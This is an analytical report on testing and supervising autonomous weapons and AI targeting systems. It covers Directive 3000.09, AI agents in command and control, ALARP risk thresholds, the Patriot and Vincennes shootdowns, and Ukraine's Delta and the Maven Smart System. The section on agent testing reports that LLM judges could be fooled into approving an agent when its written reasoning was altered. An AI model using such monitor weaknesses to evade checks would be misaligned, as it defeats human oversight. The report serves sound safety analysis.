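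Technology readiness levels, which American agencies have long used to rate new technology, do not measure any of this. They run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose additional checks on, among other things, the training data, the preparation of users and the evidence from tests. Under their framework, the people making the decision judge whether an error rate of, say, 5 per cent is tolerable for the mission.

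### Testing under Directive 3000.09

The American directive on autonomous weapons has dealt with testing since its first version in 2012, which aimed to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. Its list of causes of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, included human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, enemy cyber attacks and unanticipated battlefield situations.

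The current version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, from 2023, requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic tests of the whole weapon. These are meant to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts and uses plausible countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or get an operator's input before continuing. After any change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work. If the way the weapon operates changes, including through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need.

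In principle, these rules address most of the causes of failure described above, but they do not set a maximum failure rate, a number of trials or a level of statistical confidence. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) tried to turn such policies into requirements that engineers could test. They collected 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents. They wanted tests to represent the expected surroundings "to the greatest extent practicable", which again leaves the amount to somebody's judgement. They also noted that, by December 2021, nobody had put forward a weapon that needed the senior review, so that part of the policy had apparently gone unused in the nine years since it was written.

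Human Rights Watch observed that the 2023 revision did not radically change the original. In 2026 the White House ordered an update by 3 September, but the 2023 wording was apparently still current in November. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that the order, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, also requires annual reviews after the update.

The memorandum also requires "controllability", meaning that people can monitor what an AI system does and correct it. CSIS wants the new directive to cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as the munitions themselves. The directive's testing rules would then apply to this software, which is particularly hard to test.

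### AI agents in command and control

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. An agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses for itself which tools and sources to use. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing". In a study published in August, Richard and colleagues examined what such testing can achieve. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions behind the usual methods and argue that all eight hold less well for agents.

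| What testers usually assume | Why AI agents make this doubtful |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | Agents put together new sequences of actions |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | Agents decide which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and platforms stay the same | Users can add more after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Early variation affects every later step |
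| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| The goal stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents act on each other's unpredictable output |
| An operator can understand the system and step in | Agents may be too fast, opaque or numerous |

Sorting behaviour into classes is hard. Suppose an agent recommends moving a maintenance unit between rear areas, and moving the unit that shields the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts by type of action would class both as unit transfers and might check only one, though the second move could get many soldiers killed. It is just as hard to tell whether an agent has kept to its goal. An agent that changes its priorities may be responding sensibly to new intelligence or may have misunderstood the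 commander, and its output can look the same in both cases.

Small error rates matter more in tasks with many steps. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a fifty-step task is completed without error only about 61 per cent of the time. In practice, agents can notice and correct some mistakes, while others make further mistakes more likely, so the reliability of one step is not enough to calculate the reliability of the whole task.

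Richard and colleagues conclude that the available methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this system is safe for command and control", but they think narrower claims are within reach. Testers would first state the role and conditions their claim covers, much as makers of self-driving cars define the roads and weather their cars can handle. This resembles the operating envelope described earlier. Testers would then judge the agent's whole sequence of steps, since an agent can take a dangerous action on the way to a good final answer. For the most serious actions, a separate program would check each step against fixed rules and block any that broke them. One rule might be that no agent can send a munition a search box that contains a hospital.

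Testers would also run the same task many times to learn how much the results normally vary, so that they could tell a real change from noise. Once the system is in use, its owners could keep a frozen copy of the version that passed, feed it some of the same live inputs and check whether the two systems' outputs diverge over time. They would repeat the tests whenever an agent joined or left the team. Approval would expire on a fixed date or under stated conditions, and a named person would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

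Blocking rules and expiry dates look the most useful of these, because they work even when nobody has foreseen the failure. The rules still depend on correct information, and an agent will approve a box with a hospital in it if the map does not show the hospital. Defining the conditions is easier for cars, whose makers can list types of road and weather, than for weapons, because the enemy decides much of what happens on a battlefield. Some teams use language models to judge the steps of other agents, but in one comparison that Richard and colleagues cite, no judge did well on every type of task. In another, judges wrongly approved an agent up to 90 per cent more often when its written reasoning was altered but its actions were not.

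The study is based on a review of public documents and inferences from the known properties of agents. It did not include tests of any military system, and classified programmes may already follow some of its recommendations. It does not settle how to show that a human can supervise these agents. Its warning applies much more to a program that decides where to send two hundred howitzer munitions than to the munition itself, which has one task, fixed software and no memory.

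### How much risk to accept

Testing can never show that the risk is zero, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. One approach comes from British safety law, which requires operators to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Blanchard and colleagues describe three bands of risk under ALARP: unacceptable whatever the benefit, tolerable, and low enough to be broadly acceptable. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if the operator keeps reducing them until the burden of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

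Suppose that raising the munition's attack threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce wrong attacks from ten in 1,000 launches to four, and successful ones from 700 to 650. Under ALARP, the army would have to raise it unless losing fifty hits grossly outweighed preventing six wrong attacks. The principle keeps the army under pressure to improve and allows for circumstances, since a precaution impracticable for a platoon under fire may be easy for a planning staff. But the army itself judges what is practicable, and in a desperate war it could decide that hardly any precaution is. The standard would then loosen under enemy pressure just as more weapons came into use.

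A fixed threshold, such as no more than one wrong attack in 1,000 launches, does not loosen in this way. A buyer can write it into a contract and a tester can check it. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that accepted risk thresholds in nuclear engineering date from the Cold War, and that societies still judge safety-critical and defence systems against them. Governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI, and Khlaaf and West want the public to have a say in setting them.

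A single limit on a weapon's failure rate cannot suit both an empty desert and a village. Testing also cannot show that a weapon meets a very strict limit, because a limit of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. And a limit gives a manufacturer no reason to improve a weapon that already meets it.

Blanchard and colleagues sketch a more flexible scheme, a grid that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. As an illustration, they divide likelihood into five equal bands, the lowest of which runs from 0 to 20 per cent. "Serious" harm in that band counts as negligible risk, so a weapon that did serious harm in one launch in six would get the same rating as one that did so in one launch in 10,000. The grid is only a starting point, but a usable version would need much finer bands at the bottom, because nearly all decisions about weapons fall there.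 The same paper makes a better suggestion, to raise the rating when the evidence is weak, so that a low estimate from a few trials can get the same rating as a higher estimate from many. Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers on legal principles such as distinction, because states have not agreed on any and the choice could seem arbitrary.

ALARP already contains a fixed limit, at the top of its tolerable band, so armies do not have to choose between the two approaches. The law of armed conflict likewise combines a duty to take feasible precautions with an absolute ban on disproportionate attacks. A sensible rule for autonomous weapons would limit the rate of wrong attacks in each type of surroundings and require armies to go below that limit wherever practicable. Testers should compare the limit with the upper confidence bound on the failure rate from their trials, rather than with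 the observed rate, because a munition with no failures in a hundred trials may still go wrong three times in every hundred launches.

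## Situational awareness and whose awareness counts

Test results describe how a weapon performs under particular conditions, so they help only a commander who knows which conditions the weapon will face. Armed forces call this kind of knowledge situational awareness. The person who launches a weapon, the weapon's software and the rest of the force can each have a different degree of it. In two well-documented disasters, a ship's computer or another part of the force had correct information about an aircraft, but the people who fired on the aircraft never received the information or did not take it in.

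### Endsley's three levels

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, set out the standard account of situational awareness in 1995. She divides it into three levels: perceiving what is in the surroundings, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) illustrates the levels with a tactical commander, who perceives the location and type of enemy forces, comprehends how the arrival of some aircraft affects the commander's objectives, and projects where those aircraft will attack.

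Suppose a soldier watches drone video of the box where the howitzer munition will search. Perception is seeing a tracked vehicle with a long barrel at the edge of a wood, and several people carrying things to it. Comprehension is realising that this is a howitzer whose crew is packing up. Projection is expecting the gun to be on the road in five minutes, close to the village. The soldier could see all the details without realising that the crew is packing up, or realise this without thinking about the gun moving onto the road.

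Projection is a prediction only about the surroundings, so to foresee an attack, the soldier also has to know how the weapon behaves in them.

Researchers usually measure awareness in a simulator. In Endsley's SAGAT method, the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions. An air-defence operator might have to mark where the nearby aircraft are, identify the hostile ones and predict which will be in range in two minutes. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record and can score each level of awareness separately. Other researchers leave the simulation running and ask one question at a time, treating a slow answer as a sign that the operator had to look it up.

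Asking people how aware they felt is easier than testing what they know, but it measures confidence as much as knowledge, because people who have badly misread a situation usually don't know it. Nobody can pause a battle to run such a test, so inquiries into real incidents have to reconstruct what people knew from recordings and memories.

### The operator, the machine and the force

An operator can notice something the machine misses, as Petrov did when he doubted the Soviet missile warning in 1983. The reverse happened on the USS Vincennes in 1988, when the ship's computer had recorded the correct altitude of a climbing airliner but crew members reported that it was descending. The force as a whole can also know what one unit does not. In 2003 the headquarters that planned a British Tornado's mission knew the aircraft would be flying home to Kuwait, but the crew of an American Patriot battery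 on its route did not recognise it.

A force's awareness depends on people and machines sharing data, but they do not all need to know everything. Puscas explains that each member of a team needs awareness for their own responsibilities and must share it where their goals overlap. A complete map of friendly aircraft at headquarters does not help a missile crew that cannot receive it.

Whose awareness matters most depends on who can still change the outcome. Before launch, the commander's awareness matters most. Once a munition without a data link is in the air, only its own sensors and software can respond to what is in front of it. With a working link, a supervisor's awareness also matters if they understand the situation in time to stop the attack.

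### Whether a machine comprehends anything

Some military researchers attribute all three levels to machines. *Current and Future Challenges in Augmenting Situational Awareness for Remote Autonomous Systems* (Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an Australian Army paper, defines situational awareness as a system's ability to perceive and understand its environment. In the paper's example, a drone records the number of enemy troops, their positions and their types of artillery. Software converts these data into troop density, movement patterns and the state of the guns. Other programs then infer threats and the enemy's plan of attack, and project possible future states.

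Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1980s, gave a UN meeting on autonomous weapons the opposite answer. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) argues that nobody can translate the awareness needed to identify lawful human targets into machine code. Military rules have to leave some things open because nobody can list in advance every situation they will apply to. Soldiers fill these gaps with judgement on the spot, but a machine's designers must specify the conditions for each action unambiguously. The law also lacks a definition of a civilian that a programmer could use, since Additional Protocol I essentially defines civilians as people who are not combatants.

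The Australian paper describes how to build such a system but does not test whether its inferences are correct. A program that labels a column of vehicles "preparing to attack" may only have matched a pattern. But Suchman's argument is also weaker now that developers don't have to write a rule for every condition and current AI models can describe a photograph of soldiers with raised hands as a surrender. Suchman anticipated machine learning and objected that it still depends on data in specified formats. That objection has less force against models that accept ordinary images and text, though it still applies to a munition's classifier with a fixed list of categories.

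Someone deciding whether to use a weapon may only need to know whether it responds correctly when the meaning of a scene changes but the target looks the same. The howitzer munition fails this test because it gives the gun almost the same score when the crew is surrendering. A more capable system might pass in daylight but fail in smoke. Testers can measure this without settling whether the machine really understands the scene, much as Endsley's method judges people by their answers.

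*The Generation of Situational Awareness within Autonomous Systems* (Hew, 2006), written for the Australian defence department, proposed a different measure based on how much information about its environment a machine uses. A landmine uses one bit, pressed or not pressed. The Aegis air-defence system on the Vincennes used megabytes of radar tracks, and a cruise missile with an infrared seeker used gigabytes. The amount of information is a poor guide to comprehension, since a camera can supply millions of pixels to a program that ignores a surrender.

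Hew argues, more usefully, that awareness has to be sufficient for the situation. His study treats Aegis in its fully automatic mode as good enough for mass bomber raids over open ocean in 1984, but not for coastal waters full of civilian aircraft in 2004. Armies accepted the landmine, a simple weapon, in 1917, but by 1997 many states had agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

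During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 22 March, killing Kevin Main and David Williams, and an American F/A-18 in early April, killing Nathan White (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, MIT Technology Review, 2005). The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but their crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

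The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The Patriot's computer tracked it, matched its flight path to the profile of an anti-radiation missile, and displayed a symbol for a missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. Their missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

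The British board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. It also found that the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The crew also lacked the codes for a second, simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

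The radar detected and tracked an aircraft, but both the computer and the crew misidentified it. Their projection of an imminent strike on the battery followed from that mistake. The missing IFF reply was a gap in perception, which both treated as evidence of an enemy. American investigators put more weight on that gap. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports their conclusion that the transponder failure led to the misidentification and that the crew had followed its procedures.

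The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But the board found three shortcomings behind the attacks on allied aircraft. The main encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air-defence systems did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot was also largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust its software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights.

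With so many flights and batteries, even a rare mistake became likely. If each of the 60 batteries had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to misidentify an aircraft, and two wrong firings would be a rate of less than one per million. The true rate was higher because no battery observed every flight, but even a system that seemed almost perfect in tests could have caused these deaths.

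The board recommended fixing the IFF, improving shared awareness and giving operators more control. More control would not have been enough for the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they already made the decision to fire but had little information with which to question the computer. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably sufficient to cause the Tornado's loss, though other systems might have prevented it had they worked. The British findings fit the second point better, since a working IFF alone would have prevented the engagement.

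### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes, logs and witnesses. Only seven minutes and eight seconds passed between the first radar contact and the missile's impact.

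The crew first designated the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later, an operator reported a military transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters were thought to use, and the crew labelled it an F-14. One officer stood up and suggested it might be an airliner, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. In the last minutes, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards them. Rogers ordered the launch when the aircraft was about ten nautical miles away.

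| Point in the flight | What the ship's system recorded | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 34 nautical miles | A civilian-type code only; 6,160 feet | A military code as well; 9,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| Around launch | Above 12,000 feet, climbing, about 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed the IFF interrogator at the airfield, and someone had to adjust its range setting by hand to follow the airliner. The investigators considered this explanation plausible but could not verify it.

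They found the reports of descent harder to explain. The petty officer who made most of them had a console showing a steady climb. Two medical officers suggested stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story may reject facts that contradict it. The air-defence officer passed the reports to Rogers without checking the readout in front of him. Rogers was watching the gunboats on the large displays, which could not show altitude in real time.

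Data on the tapes may help explain the wrong speed. The airliner had briefly carried the track number 4474 before the system changed it to 4131. By 06:52, 4474 belonged to another aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, and one operator called up that number for five seconds. Confusion between the two aircraft could explain why crew members remembered 445 knots. That alone would not explain the figure of 7,800 feet, because the other aircraft was then at 11,900 feet.

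The sensors tracked the airliner's movement correctly, but the crew's comprehension failed when they decided it was an F-14. That mistaken belief then seems to have distorted what some of them perceived and led them to expect an attack. Endsley's levels therefore do not always work in one direction, from perception to comprehension to projection, because people also look for facts that fit what they already believe.

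A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had recorded much the same altitude and transponder code. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrimage flight and telling an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing this. Members of the force had therefore identified the aircraft correctly, but their identification never reached the Vincennes.

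The investigation found no negligence and said Aegis had performed excellently. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. General George Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal", while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have settled the matter, given the other warning signs and the lack of time. Both accepted Rogers's decision. Puscas blames a poor display and too much trust in Aegis. The criticism of the display is well founded, and Crowe wanted altitude trends shown on the large screens. But Aegis did not identify aircraft types. The crew added the F-14 label and then trusted each other's reports over the correct data from Aegis.

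*Machine Failing* (2024) presents the Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes as failures of software development and acquisition. This helps explain why a range setting had to be moved by hand and why important information was hard to see, but the Vincennes crew is also part of the explanation, since the correct altitude was on their consoles.

On 22 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, repeated part of the mistake when it fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. Both aviators in the jet it hit ejected and survived. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness". Breaking Defense (2025) reported that they also criticised the crew's reliance on the ship's technology and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet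 Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the carrier group, and crew members' failure to challenge mistakes forcefully.

### Experiments on operators' awareness

Experiments show that automation can reduce awareness even outside combat. Endsley and Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), gave people a navigation task with a computer that did anything from offering advice to making every decision. When the computer failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide for themselves. They still perceived the basic facts, but they understood the situation less well than people who had done the task manually. The loss was smaller when the computer only gave advice.

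*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but worsened awareness and performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. Autonomous weapons do this by definition, since they select and attack targets. However, the experiments used simulated tasks and do not show how large the loss would be in a trained weapon crew.

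The more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisors are to notice when they need to take over, a dilemma Puscas calls the "automation conundrum." People also cannot watch a quiet screen attentively for hours. Designers can ask them to search for particular objects or check the system's status, but one expert Puscas interviewed thought supervisors needed meaningful work throughout. Drone operators in earlier studies, for instance, wanted to control where the camera pointed and leave the flying to the machine.

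Another remedy is to display the machine's reasoning and intentions. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Thirty people directed several uncrewed vehicles through 24 simulated missions, choosing between two plans that a software agent proposed. In each block of eight missions, the agent preferred the wrong plan three times. The display showed the plan alone, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan with the agent's reasoning and an indication of uncertainty. People made better choices when the display showed more, and their workload and response time did not increase.

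The study measured choices, trust and workload, but not awareness. A 2022 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir covered 17 experiments on such displays and found promising effects on awareness and performance, generally without extra workload. The evidence for explanations during an operation is therefore better than Wood's argument implies, at least where people have time to read them.

In *Do Concurrent Task Demands Impact the Benefit of Automation Transparency?* (2023), Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave people a vehicle-management task and made some of them do another task at the same time. Without the extra task, more information about the software's reasoning helped people decide when to follow its advice. With the extra task, the added information made people decide faster and trust the software more, but it also made them more inclined to agree with the software whether or not it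 was right. A display that explains the software's reasoning could therefore make a busy weapon supervisor more likely to approve a wrong attack.

### One person supervising many weapons

Suppose each munition in a group has a working data link and reports a possible target every ten minutes on average, at random times. A supervisor needs 20 seconds to check each report. If *s* is the time per check and *ρ* is the share of the supervisor's time that checking takes up, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

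wait = *ρs* / 2(1 − *ρ*)

| Munitions | Share of time spent checking | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 28 | 93% | 140 seconds |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

If the munitions dive after 30 seconds unless somebody stops them, a supervisor of 28 will be too late to stop most attacks. If the munitions instead wait for approval, the howitzers may have moved. The figure of 20 seconds may also be optimistic, because the supervisor has to rebuild awareness each time by working out which munition it is, what is near it, and where friendly troops are. If that adds ten seconds, even 20 munitions are too many to keep up with. Real reports would also tend to come in bursts, when the fighting is heaviest and the supervisor is busiest.

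People can direct larger groups if they give orders to the group instead of checking each machine. In the final field exercise of OFFSET, an American research programme on swarms in cities, Adams, Hamell and Walker monitored a commander who directed more than 100 robots. Sensors the commander wore suggested periods of overload, each lasting only minutes. The exercise shows that one person can keep a swarm on its mission, but it doesn't show that the person could judge whether each of a hundred attacks was lawful.

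Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, accept that as machines become more autonomous and numerous, people will move from control to command. A commander would set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leave the details to the machines, as commanders in many Western armies already do with subordinates. But this style of command depends on a shared understanding of the problem. A junior officer who finds refugees instead of the expected tanks will usually understand that the commander would want to know, but a munition will report them only if its designers have given it a way to identify them as important.

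The number of weapons one person can safely supervise depends on what that person has to decide. Someone who must approve every target can supervise only as many weapons as leave time to examine each target properly, even when several appear at once. A person supervising a larger group can watch for signs that the weapons are failing in the same way, such as several diving at the same kind of unexpected object, and needs a way to stop them all at once. For individual attacks, that supervisor relies on the limits set before launch and on how predictable the weapons are within them, much as the user of a munition with no data link does.

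## How live sensing and intelligence are meant to reduce unpredictability

In 1988 and 2003, crews fired on aircraft even though their own side already had correct information about them. Armed forces and their suppliers hope to prevent such mistakes by collecting live data from as many sources as possible and sharing it widely.

*Solutions for Scalable Situational Awareness in Remote Autonomous Systems*, by Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues, says that for autonomous machines to support military operations effectively, "these systems must have situational awareness". Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that its Delta system lets troops "take decisions on the basis of up-to-date information". CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes documents in which Palantir, the American company that builds the system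 for the Pentagon, promises "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". The Pentagon's AI office wants connected sensors to give commanders "a clearer picture of the current situation in the fog of war".

None of them claims outright that live data make an autonomous weapon predictable. The Australian researchers write about the information a machine has about its surroundings, and the others write about what people know. Concluding that live data make a weapon predictable requires assuming that people who know which surroundings it will meet also know how it behaves in them. Where that is true, live data can greatly improve a forecast, as the terrain report did for weapon B.

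### From a sensor to a decision

Suppose a reconnaissance drone watches the area where the howitzer munition will search. Software detects objects in each image and tracks them by linking detections from one image to the next. It predicts where an object should appear next from its last position, speed and direction, looks for a detection near that point and corrects its estimate. A vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour moves ten metres a second, so the software will probably treat a detection twelve metres further along the road a second later as the same vehicle. If the vehicle drives under trees, the software can only extrapolate from its last estimate.

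Tracking shows where an object is heading, which a single photograph cannot, and keeps its recorded position up to date. A howitzer that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour is within 500 metres of where a drone saw it a minute ago, but after forty minutes it could be 20 kilometres away and outside the weapon's search area.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. Suppose a radar locates a vehicle with a typical error of 30 metres and a camera does so with a typical error of 40 metres. If the errors are independent, the best estimate is an average that weights each sensor by one over the square of its error, which here gives the radar 64 per cent of the weight and the camera 36 per cent. If the radar places the vehicle 100 metres north of a crossroads and the camera places it 150 metres north, the fused estimate is 118 metres. Its typical error is

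1 / √(1/30² + 1/40²) = 24 metres

which is better than either sensor achieves alone. Fusing different kinds of sensor can help more than this, because a radar works through cloud and a camera shows what kind of vehicle it is. According to the Australian researchers, American F-35 fighters already fuse their own sensor data with data from other F-35s in the squadron.

The calculation assumes that both sensors observed the same vehicle. If there are two vehicles near the crossroads, the fused estimate may be an empty point between them. The Vincennes crew may have made a related mistake by confusing the airliner's track with another aircraft's.

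A commander has to know more than a target's position, including where friendly troops and civilians are. A US Army caption in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) describes Maven as processing data "from weather to troop locations", and Ukrinform's *DELTA battlefield awareness system helps Ukraine obliterate Russian equipment worth $15B* reports that Ukraine has tested Delta in scenarios for collecting the positions of its own and friendly units. Friendly troops are easier to track than civilians, since they can carry transmitters and want their own side to know where they are. Civilians do not report their positions to an army, so somebody has to work them out from video, local reports and knowledge of daily life.

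Some of that knowledge does not come from sensors. Jagarlamudi and colleagues give the example of machines that monitor a city and misclassify crowded streets as a threat because they have no calendar of public holidays. The level of detail matters too. If a report places a howitzer only to within 50 metres, the commander cannot tell whether it is next to the farmhouse or on the far side of a field.

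With a current picture of the area, the user can set better limits before launch. In an earlier example, a howitzer was equally likely to be at any of twenty places in the box, one of them a village square where a strike would kill about ten people. Suppose a drone watches the square and would spot a howitzer there nine times in ten. If it sees none, the chance that the howitzer is in the square falls from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and the expected number of deaths falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, although the munition is the same. The improvement lasts only as long as the howitzer stays out of the square, so the user may also want to exclude the village from the box.

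With a working link, the user can also change the limits after launch. The American MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone, receives mission commands by satellite, including orders to attack. Through a similar link, the user could send the howitzer munition a new search box or an order to abort. The link reduces unpredictability partly by giving the user this control. A supervisor who will reliably call off any attack near civilians can predict that none will occur, even without knowing which howitzer the munition will choose.

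Jagarlamudi and colleagues find that the machines used in current wars lack "fully functional situational awareness" and rely heavily on operators' commands or preset parameters. For now, people do much of the work of connecting live information to a weapon. Most of the machines can use only the data sources that their designers chose in advance. The American OFFSET programme envisaged up to 250 drones and ground robots that share information with each other, but even these cannot find new data sources for themselves.

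### Ukraine's Delta

Delta is a shared digital map that Ukrainian commanders can open on a laptop, tablet or phone, according to Janes. It combines drone video, satellite data, other sensors and reports from troops. According to Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, the organisation Aerorozvidka began developing Delta in 2015, and the map helped commanders defend Kyiv in 2022. Ukraine extended it to all levels of its forces in August 2025.

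Troops add more than eight million objects to the map every month, about three a second. Delta also carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and an AI program called Avengers searches some of them for enemy equipment. Averre reports that Avengers analyses more than 100,000 streams a month. If both figures count streams the same way, that is roughly one in twenty, so people still have to find the targets in the rest.

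In October 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reported that Delta's AI took 2.2 seconds on average to detect enemy equipment, with 70 per cent accuracy for "unique units". The accuracy figure could mean that 70 per cent of its detections are correct or that it finds 70 per cent of the equipment in view. A commander would need to know which meaning applies to predict attacks on the wrong targets.

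The ministry's main evidence for Delta's effect is the number of recorded drone hits, which rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June and 257,264 in October. ZN.UA's *Смертельна пастка на милю*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times investigation, says the system has cut the time between detecting a target and striking it to seconds. Specialists check the video of each strike, so the hits are better documented than most wartime claims. But a hit does not always destroy its target, and units have an incentive to record every hit because they earn points they can spend on new equipment.

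Ukraine has also been changing its drones and tactics, so the rise in hits does not show how much Delta contributed. It shows even less about predictability, because the published totals leave out misses and strikes on the wrong object, and October's hits could have come from 300,000 launches or from a million. People still control most Ukrainian drones to a significant extent, so the record is mainly evidence that a shared live map helps *people* find and hit targets.

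Delta may have a more direct effect on autonomous weapons through its archive. Its developers have collected about five million labelled battlefield images, most of them from Delta, to train target-recognition software. Britain and Denmark have arranged access to the platform that holds these images. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta itself, but Mukhina (2026) reports in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* that it will not get Ukraine's combat data. German forces would have Delta's map but would need other images to train target-recognition software.

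### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project's first programs searched that video for objects. The later Maven Smart System shows the detected objects on one map with other data. By 2024, the American command for the Middle East was feeding the system data from 179 sources.

Maven marks a possible target with a yellow box on the user's screen. CSIS says the map also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. The user can select the target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

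The best-documented effect is that a small staff can do more work. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported in September that the number of users had doubled since January to over 100,000.

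All these figures measure speed and volume. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but the figures cannot be used to check this, because they don't include how many targets were correctly identified or how many civilians died. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered a Washington hearing where critics disputed that people can keep up with AI targeting. A strike on an Iranian school had already raised doubts about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), published in March.

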